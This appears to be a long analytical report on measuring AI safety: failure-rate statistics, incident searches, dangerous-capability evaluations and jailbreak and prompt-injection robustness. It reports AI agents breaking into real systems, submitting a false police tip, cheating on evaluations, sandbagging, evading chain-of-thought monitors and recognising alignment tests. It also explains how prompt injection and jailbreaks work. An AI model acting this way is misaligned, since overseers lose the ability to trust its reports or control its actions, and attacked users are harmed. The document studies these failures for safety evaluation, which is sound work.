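Driving is the best-known example because the death rate for human drivers is already roughly known. In the United States in 2013, it was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and no fleet known at the time was that large, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016).

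That is the best case, in which nobody dies. To measure a death rate of the same size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough.

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their calculation requires miles without a death, and the total distance doesn't show whether anyone died. The cars also took ten years to cover that distance, and they did so on public roads, so no regulator could have used the record to decide whether to allow them there in the first place.

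A count of failures can support a strong comparative claim when the failures are frequent enough and somebody has counted the miles, as with crashes involving Waymo's cars. Over 220 million miles to the end of March, Waymo (2026) counted 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than it estimated human drivers would have had in the same areas. An independent study of about 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's comparison depends on its own estimate, but the independent study found a large difference in the same direction.

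*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, criticizes Kalra and Paddock for reasoning as if nobody knew anything about a car except its mileage. It argues that any company developing a vehicle would take many precautions, and considers how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. The answer depends heavily on how much confidence there was before the driving.

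Suppose a model is either good, failing once in a million requests, or bad, failing once in 1,000, and it passes 3,000 tests. A bad model would pass them all about 5% of the time. Reviewers who were 50% confident beforehand that the model was good can now be 95% confident. They would end above 99% if they had started at 90%, but at only 69% if they had started at 10%. Because the result depends on their starting confidence, reviewers have a statistical reason to want evidence about how the developer designed and trained the model as well as its final test results. Strong claims remain hard to prove even with that evidence.

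### Where AI breaks the assumptions

All of these calculations assume that trials are independent and that test conditions match real use. These assumptions are reasonable for light bulbs but much less so for AI models.

Real users send inputs that testers never thought of. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which versions of Claude, its AI model, broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had never before tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. However many other exercises Claude had passed, there had been no trials of this kind, so its record set no upper limit on how often it would fail them.

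Attackers make a model's failure rate harder to predict because they choose their inputs. If one request in a million produces a dangerous answer, and requests arrive at random, a model handling a billion requests a day gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day. But someone who finds a request that produces a dangerous answer can send it repeatedly and post it online for others to use. The failure rate then depends on how hard people search for such requests, which an average over ordinary requests does not measure.

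The copies of a model also share every weakness. A developer may run thousands of copies with the same parameters, so an input that defeats one will probably defeat the rest. In one of the Anthropic incidents, four separate runs of the same exercise attacked the same real target. Counting those runs as four independent failures would overstate the evidence, and passes can be overcounted in the same way. If testers make 10,000 messages by changing the names in 100 templates, the result may provide little more evidence than 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate could be nearer 3 in 100 than 3 in 10,000. Shared weaknesses can also cause many failures at once, so a service with a low average failure rate over a year may still fail thousands of people in one afternoon.

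Finally, the count has to start again with each new version. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, so an average across the three would not describe any of them. The improvement is encouraging, but it could not have been predicted from the older model's record.

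### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A count of passes and failures leaves out information about near misses. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Two queries can therefore both pass a single test even though one is a thousand times more likely to fail the next. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found a way to recover some of this information. They call the chance that a query gets the harmful answer its elicitation probability.

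Most of the danger comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the harmful behavior, and a larger set of queries will usually contain one with an even higher probability. The forecasting method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict extreme floods. Researchers estimate the elicitation probability p for each query in a small sample, take the ten highest, and plot −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of queries. If the points fall on a straight line, the researchers extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

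To illustrate the line with invented numbers, suppose the worst of ten queries causes a failure once in 10^9 attempts, the worst of 100 once in 10^6, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10^4. Each tenfold increase in queries cuts the exponent by a third. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will cause a failure about once in 460 attempts, the worst of 100,000 once in 60, and the worst of a million once in 15. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have recorded no failures.

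To see whether real models behave this way, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and compared forecasts made from small samples with the results in larger ones. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true misuse risk 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst query came that close. The misses could be large, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, although most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

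They also tested their forecasts on behavior that doesn't require a malicious user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about whether to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The worst-case forecasts were off by five percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what an agent would do with real access.

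The largest deployments in these experiments were 1,000 times the size of the test sample. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests is a millionfold jump, and Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far but have not checked. They also left out changes in what users ask and attackers who adapt to the model's replies. The bad behaviour has to be defined before its probability can be estimated, so the method would not have predicted Anthropic's incidents, which arose in a situation the company's testers had not anticipated. The method is most useful as a warning. A forecast that failures will appear at full scale is a good reason to hold back a release, but a reassuring forecast applies only to the behaviours and kinds of queries in the sample.

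### What incident searches have found

A popular model gets plenty of trials once it is in use. At a billion requests a day, three days would supply the three billion clean requests in the last row of the table. Knowing which requests were clean is harder. A car crash leaves a damaged car and usually a report, but when an agent exceeds its instructions, somebody has to find the relevant part of the log and recognise what happened.

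Anthropic's searches in 2026 show how hard that is. Its staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July they disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, they found another set from exercises with internet access, which the first search had left out. This set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

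Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The search found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still do that one time in sixteen. Running the clean-record calculation in reverse gives a 95% lower limit of about 47% on the detection rate. The rate for unknown incidents could be lower than this result suggests, because Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. Still, even a search that catches half would be very unlikely to miss all of twenty more incidents of the same sort. The result is good evidence against a large number of similar hidden break-ins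 and weak evidence against a few. It provides much less evidence about misconduct that leaves no sign of internet access, because the first stage would have filtered it out.

Some failures are also harder to detect because of what makes them serious. When Anthropic tested monitors on the incidents, its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. But a set of monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning misled the monitors.

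The choice of denominator matters even more. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts of exercises where internet access seemed possible is a rate of one in 47,000. Four in 481 million transcripts, a huge number of which offered no such opportunity, is one in 120 million. In the recreated exercise, where runs were set up to reproduce the problem, Mythos 5 did serious harm in about four runs out of five. These rates describe much the same conduct, but the highest is nearly 100 million times the lowest. Someone deciding whether to run an agent on a badly isolated network should look at the rate from the recreated exercise, because the rate of one in 120 million would mislead them.

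### Counts without denominators

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This count doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are worse than Anthropic's, or that they were at their worst in early summer, because OpenAI may have run more agents, searched harder or counted milder cases. Anthropic's count of four also depends on how an incident is defined, since it leaves out one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

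Suppose one company finds 19 violations in ten billion agent sessions, using monitors that catch 90% of violations. Another finds four in ten million sessions, using monitors that catch 20%. After accounting for missed violations, the first company's rate is about two per billion sessions and the second's is about two per million. The second company's rate is nearly a thousand times higher even though it found fewer violations, so ranking the companies by their counts alone would put them in the wrong order.

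Late discovery also distorts the record. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident.

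A public list of AI incidents compiled in early August would have omitted both cases and the January break-in, which Anthropic had not yet found. The latest months in such a list will therefore tend to look better than they were. Legal reporting deadlines, which a later section covers, do not help with incidents that nobody has noticed.

Some published figures do have a denominator. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives monitoring results per completion (one output of the model). Monitors flagged fewer than 0.01% of completions for getting around restrictions and fewer than 0.0002% for clear dishonesty. These rates are much more useful than a list of cases because a reader can scale them up. In a billion completions, they would mean fewer than 100,000 flags for getting around restrictions and fewer than 2,000 for clear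 dishonesty. The rates include only what the monitors detected, so the true rates could be higher. The monitors also found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task) and no long-term strategic deception. A zero is least informative for these two behaviors, because a model that was good at either would be hard to catch.

One confirmed incident is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, even if the total number of runs is unknown. The break-ins disprove the claim that Claude would never attack a real company during an exercise. They also disprove the claim that Anthropic's pre-release audits would have given warning, and Anthropic itself says that they did not. But showing that a failure can happen does not show that it happens often enough to make the system unsafe. That claim requires a failure rate, as does the claim that the system is safe.

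### A record that could support a claim

Waymo's reporting is a useful model. Waymo publishes crashes per million miles beside a human benchmark, with 95% confidence intervals, and charts only those cities where it has driven far enough for a comparison. Waymo also follows the timetable of federal crash reporting when it updates the figures. A record for AI agents would need some equivalent of each, along with a measure of detection that a car company can largely do without:

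- a definition of each kind of failure and its severity, fixed before the search starts
- the number of opportunities for that failure, such as sessions in which an agent could reach live systems
- the model version, the tools it had and the safeguards that were switched on
- the share of failures that the monitors catch
- the dates on which each incident happened, came to light and reached the people affected
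- a comparison, for example with an earlier model or with people doing the same work.

Detection is the hardest item, but a developer can measure it by planting known violations among real transcripts and seeing how many the reviewers find. A hypothetical company reports two million sessions with live access for one version of its agent over three months. Its monitors caught 180 of 200 planted violations and found no real ones. If the detection rate is 90%, the limit is 3/(2,000,000 × 0.9), or about 1.7 violations per million sessions. That limit is too low if the planted violations were easier to spot than real ones, which outside reviewers could check by writing their own test violations.

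## Tests of dangerous capabilities before release

Before release, developers test whether a model has the skills that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. They can't judge these risks by counting failures, because the model has no record of use and even one such attack would be unacceptable. Low scores are the main evidence for an inability argument, while high scores mean that the developer needs stronger safeguards.

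### From a feared harm to a test score

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure like the one in the water company example. A developer lists threats, sets proxy tasks and takes an agreed step, such as holding back the release, if the model succeeds. A capability threshold determines when that step is due. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, and capability thresholds are the first shared element it lists.

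The wording of the thresholds leaves room for judgement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it can give novices "meaningful" help in creating known severe threats, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. The framework requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a High model before deploying it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. The framework does not define "meaningful" or "sufficiently" numerically.

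The next judgement is about what stops people from doing the harm today. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesizes that novices get stuck on hands-on laboratory skills, so its tests for the High level are about experiments that have gone wrong. If the main obstacle were obtaining materials, these tests would measure the wrong thing. OpenAI compared Astra with human experts. It set the threshold at about the 80th percentile of expert scores for three of the tests, and used the experts' most common answers for the one on tacit knowledge.

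| Test | Experts | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 virology questions | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on errors in published lab protocols | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on tacit knowledge | expert consensus | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

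With only 12 experts, an 80th percentile depends on the scores of one or two people. The scoring rule can also change the result. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra refused or only partly answered about 16 of the 60 questions. It scores well below the threshold if these count as wrong and well above it if they count as right. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give about 86% here. OpenAI takes the cautious approach of counting them as right, because a refusal can hide knowledge that the model has. This puts Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI therefore treats the model as High, but notes that two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative and that laboratory studies with real people might change the verdict.

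People also make the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the capability results and a separate report on safeguards, then judges how much risk is left. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

The procedure supports a claim of inability only if several assumptions hold. For a model that already exists, Barnett and Thiergart list three main ones, the same as in the water company case: the list of threats is complete, the proxy tasks are valid and elicitation is adequate. They think developers may be able to justify all three when the worry is a human attacker, because testers can consult experts in the field and give themselves more access than an attacker would have. They see no clear way to justify all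 three when the worry is a model acting on its own, because it might find a route that no person has considered and that requires none of the skills tested.

Developers also use tests to predict what the next model will be able to do, by watching for milder "precursor" abilities. Barnett and Thiergart count seven assumptions behind these forecasts:

- the developer has considered every threat relevant to the next generation of models
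- the proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities well
- the dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors
- testers bring out the precursors fully
- the gap between precursor and danger is wide enough for testers to catch the first before the second arrives
- the developer is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computing power
- the resulting forecasts are accurate.

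In 2024 they found that nobody could rigorously justify assuming that precursors come first, or assuming how large the gap is. OpenAI has since supplied one data point. It released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical on 1 September, so its lower threshold gave about seven months' warning, though the next warning could be shorter.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, have outside experts review the defence, and halt development if it is inadequate. This standard would be hard to meet, since Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified.

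Weak elicitation is the easiest of these problems to quantify. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised a model's budget on simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this result and concludes that such a score measures performance at that budget, not the most the model can do. Scaffolding, which OpenAI calls the "harness", has a similar effect. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep using it. A customer could make the same improvement after release.

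A model might also sandbag, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

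Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment is evidence that it can, but not that it would do so unprompted. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would choose to score low by leading it to believe that a high score might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of those samples, compared with none of the control samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, and it may have behaved well for that reason. A developer that relies on low scores now has to argue that its model has no motive to fake them, because monitoring alone can't establish whether it did.

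Proxy tasks can also differ too much from the harmful task they stand in for. OpenAI can't ask a model to design a new pathogen, so one of its tests for the Critical level in biology asks the model to predict how mutations affect the function of SHP2, a well-studied human protein. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes the choice as difficult. Astra scored 0.40. This is some evidence that the model lacks a skill useful for designing pathogens, but whether performance on SHP2 predicts the ability to design a pathogen is a matter of expert opinion.

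An older test, which OpenAI is retiring, gave a low score that is hard to interpret. Astra saw five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, and scored 0.0%. If naming the right candidate earned credit, random guessing would have scored 20% on average, so the zero probably has more to do with how the model approached the task than with its knowledge of proteins. Some intermediate versions had an advantage because a label in the test software revealed that there was only one right answer.

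### How a high score can mislead

That leaked label is a small example of a common problem. A model can score well without using the skill being tested, and the models of 2026 often try to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking exercises in which a model searches a simulated system for a hidden string of characters, with rules about what it may attack. AISI counted any action that was out of scope or against the rules as cheating. Every model it examined tried to cheat in some runs, though none was prompted to. Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions and attacking computers outside the exercise.

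In one exercise, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to reach AISI's own evaluation systems using an outside internet service that it set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against weaker infrastructure.

More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. Asking the models afterwards was little help, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often had not mentioned it in their reasoning either. AISI used an automated monitor to count the attempts and treats the counts as lower bounds. For the capability results it publishes, its staff also read transcripts by hand. As far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated a score, but they could have missed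 cheating that was hidden carefully enough.

Cheating by a model can greatly change its test results. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take a human. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting loopholes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

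Remembering training data can also inflate a model's score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used it to break in. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws published after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

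An inflated score on a dangerous-capability test is usually less harmful than one that is too low, since it leads a developer to add safeguards the model may not need. There are exceptions. If last year's model got a high score by cheating, a real jump in this year's model will look small. And a model that attacks the computers running the test has shown some hacking ability, even if it should get no credit for the task.

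### Astra at the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

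The best evidence came from laboratory tests on real, widely used software. OpenAI's security specialists supervised but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had an attack that escaped a web browser's protective sandbox. The specialists then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and did not name the products.

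An outside test by the security company Irregular partly supports this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. By the calculation in the previous section, seven failures are too few to rule out a true success rate as high as 35%. Irregular's difficulty labels are also rough, since Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

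The two sets of results can both be right, because the targets and conditions differed. But it is still debatable whether Astra can break into "many" hardened systems, as the threshold requires, because OpenAI's public account gives details of only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious answer, which is reasonable for a decision that brings in safeguards. The browser attack alone also makes it very hard to argue that Astra lacks the ability.

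The case for releasing Astra therefore depends on safeguards that stop people from using the model for serious attacks and stop the model from taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to prepare these safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more reliably, limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities, and added monitors that can halt a task. Monitoring has already become weaker in an important respect, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. The next section covers how well such defences withstand attack.

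According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models could give such help, but developers could no longer rely on the argument that the models were safe because they lacked this ability.

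### How big a jump Claude Mythos Preview was

A model can cross a threshold with a small improvement, so people deciding how fast to patch their software also want to know how much more capable it is than earlier models. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it announced a leap in the model's ability both to find software flaws and to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the public evidence for a leap in each ability.

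The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks of exploiting flaws into one index. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models. Epoch AI found that this was because some of the tests used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and several benchmarks were too nearly solved to tell the models apart.

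The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It said the model's practical advantage may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

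The spike in discoveries was harder to interpret than benchmark results because nobody had held the budget fixed, although people often prefer real-world evidence of this kind. Benchmarks, in turn, may not show how a model would perform outside the test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, but the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, as Quinn reported in the trade publication Digit.

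### What model reports leave out

Outsiders can weigh results like these only if the developer describes the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

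The omissions changed what a reader would conclude:

- Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although on one of the six the experts had taken a harder version.
- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used an easier format. In the format that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.
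- Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without a sample question, so readers could not tell whether it called for recalling facts or for planning.

Two of the three reviewers also work at GovAI, applying the criteria took some subjective judgement, and the developers wrote their reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues reduced the first two problems by assessing most tests independently before comparing their assessments, and by sending their findings to the companies. They also chose these reports because they were among the most detailed. OpenAI's 2026 card for Astra does better on several points, giving the number of questions, the human baseline and the effect of refusals for its laboratory tests.

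Poor reporting extends well beyond biology. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the scores it tracked, the source left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

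In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to state which claim a test is meant to support, because different claims need different setups. To estimate what a model can do at its best, testers should use the best harness and budget that a capable user would have. To compare two models, they should hold the conditions equal, even if that understates what both can do. To test safeguards, they should match the effort of a real attacker. OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for loophole-seeking, refusals, memorised answers, broken tasks and sandbagging. Developers would prevent much confusion by following the same rule in their own reports, where readers now often have to guess the claim from the score.

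### From test results to real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three causes for the evaluation gap, which good reporting does not close. First, many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are named for. A multiple-choice format, for instance, can let a model find the answer by a shortcut. Second, benchmark scores fail to predict behaviour with real users. In one study, language models trained to sound warmer made errors such as unsafe medical advice more often, by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Third, the uses of a general-purpose model are too varied for anyone to foresee every way it could fail.

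The gap matters least for evidence that a model *can* do something. One success is enough if someone has read the transcript and ruled out cheating. Reporting the cost makes the result more informative, since an attack that works once in 50 attempts is still a serious threat if each attempt costs ten dollars. Running the same test on two models under equal conditions also gives good evidence of which is more capable at that task, even if the task doesn't resemble real life.

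Low scores can support the narrower claim that a given version, with given tools and a given budget, falls short by a stated margin. The claim is more convincing if the margin is wide and testers used a version without refusal training, as OpenAI did for several of its Critical biology tests. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, Astra's best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. On another, about engineering the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, it scored 0.528, almost the same as its predecessor, against a threshold of 0.600. The lack of progress between the two models is reassuring, but the margin is so small that OpenAI would need to repeat the test whenever the model gets better tools.

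## Robustness tests and mathematical proof

The case for releasing Astra depends on safeguards that hold up when people try to get past them. Developers report both this resistance to attack and ordinary reliability as percentages, but they are different properties. Reliability is average performance on the inputs a system usually receives, while resistance to attack depends on the worst input somebody can find with the time, skill and access they have. An assistant that summarises 100,000 ordinary emails correctly is very reliable, but if one hostile email can make it forward its owner's private messages, an attacker will send that email.

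Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as advice on making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants an instruction in material that an agent will read while working for the user, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. The attacker may then be able to steal the user's data, delete files or make unauthorised payments. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the attacker need not pick a target, because one email sent to a thousand people can compromise every agent that summarises it.

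The victim may not find out about the attack either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition that judged attacks on whether the agent did something harmful and whether it left its user unaware. If an agent sends money to an attacker and then reports only routine work, the user won't know to raise the alarm.

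### What a bypass costs

Before an attack test, the testers decide what counts as a break, such as a usable answer to a question the company's policy forbids the model to answer. They also decide what the attackers may know, how much time and how many attempts they get, and which safeguards are switched on. Skilled people, or a model trained to attack, then try to cause a break within those limits. Afterwards, someone has to check the quality of any answers they obtained, because an attack can get a reply from the model but ruin its content.

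The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, defines a successful attack as a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests. The answers it extracts must also be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute's experts found such a jailbreak for every system they had tested.

If every system fails, buyers can't use a pass or fail result to see which one is better protected, but they can compare how much effort it took to break each one. Safes have long been rated this way. The rating gives the number of minutes a safe held out against experts with stated tools, and nobody takes it to mean that the safe will never open.

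By this measure there was progress. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in about 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's press release on the findings, describes this increase in effort as a 40-fold improvement between model generations.

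That description is generous, because the figure comes from two systems, with one successful attack on each, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found much less progress in other subjects, and basic, publicly available attacks still worked on some recent systems. It also found that a model's capability was almost unrelated to its robustness, accounting for about 10% of the variation, and that a company's effort on defences seemed to matter far more. Open-weight models were especially hard to protect, because their users can remove the safeguards.

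Seven hours is also less than one working day. An expert has to spend that time only once, and can then share the result with people who could never have found it themselves. They can use it until the developer notices and closes the gap. The protection therefore depends on what else the developer does, such as watching for repeated attempts and banning the accounts behind them. The UK AI Security Institute expects safeguards to delay misuse but not to prevent all of it. It hopes the delay gives other defences time to improve before the same ability becomes cheap and widely available. The institute also warns that its result measures whether the model complied, which is not the same as risk, because the answers might be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

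Developers' own reports from 2026 are more optimistic. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports the same for the newer model. Given the institute's record, the strength of this evidence depends on how long skilled people searched for one. Anthropic remained cautious and gave Opus 5.5's filters a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms.

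### Attack rates and the number of attempts

Tests of prompt injection usually report how often an attack succeeds, but that rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker had. VentureBeat cited a test from the system card Anthropic published in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

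If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success each time, the success rate after k attempts would have been 1 − (1 − 0.178)^k, which reaches 78.6% after about eight attempts. The real attacker needed up to 200, so the cases must have differed a great deal. In some, the attack succeeded almost at once, while about a fifth withstood every attempt. A developer therefore has to measure the long-run risk, because it can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate.

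The September 2026 cards from both Anthropic and OpenAI use a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from its public competitions, in partnership with British and American government institutes and several developers. It has about 1,800 attacks meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money without permission. The percentages below estimate the chance that at least one attack works within the given number of attempts.

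| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

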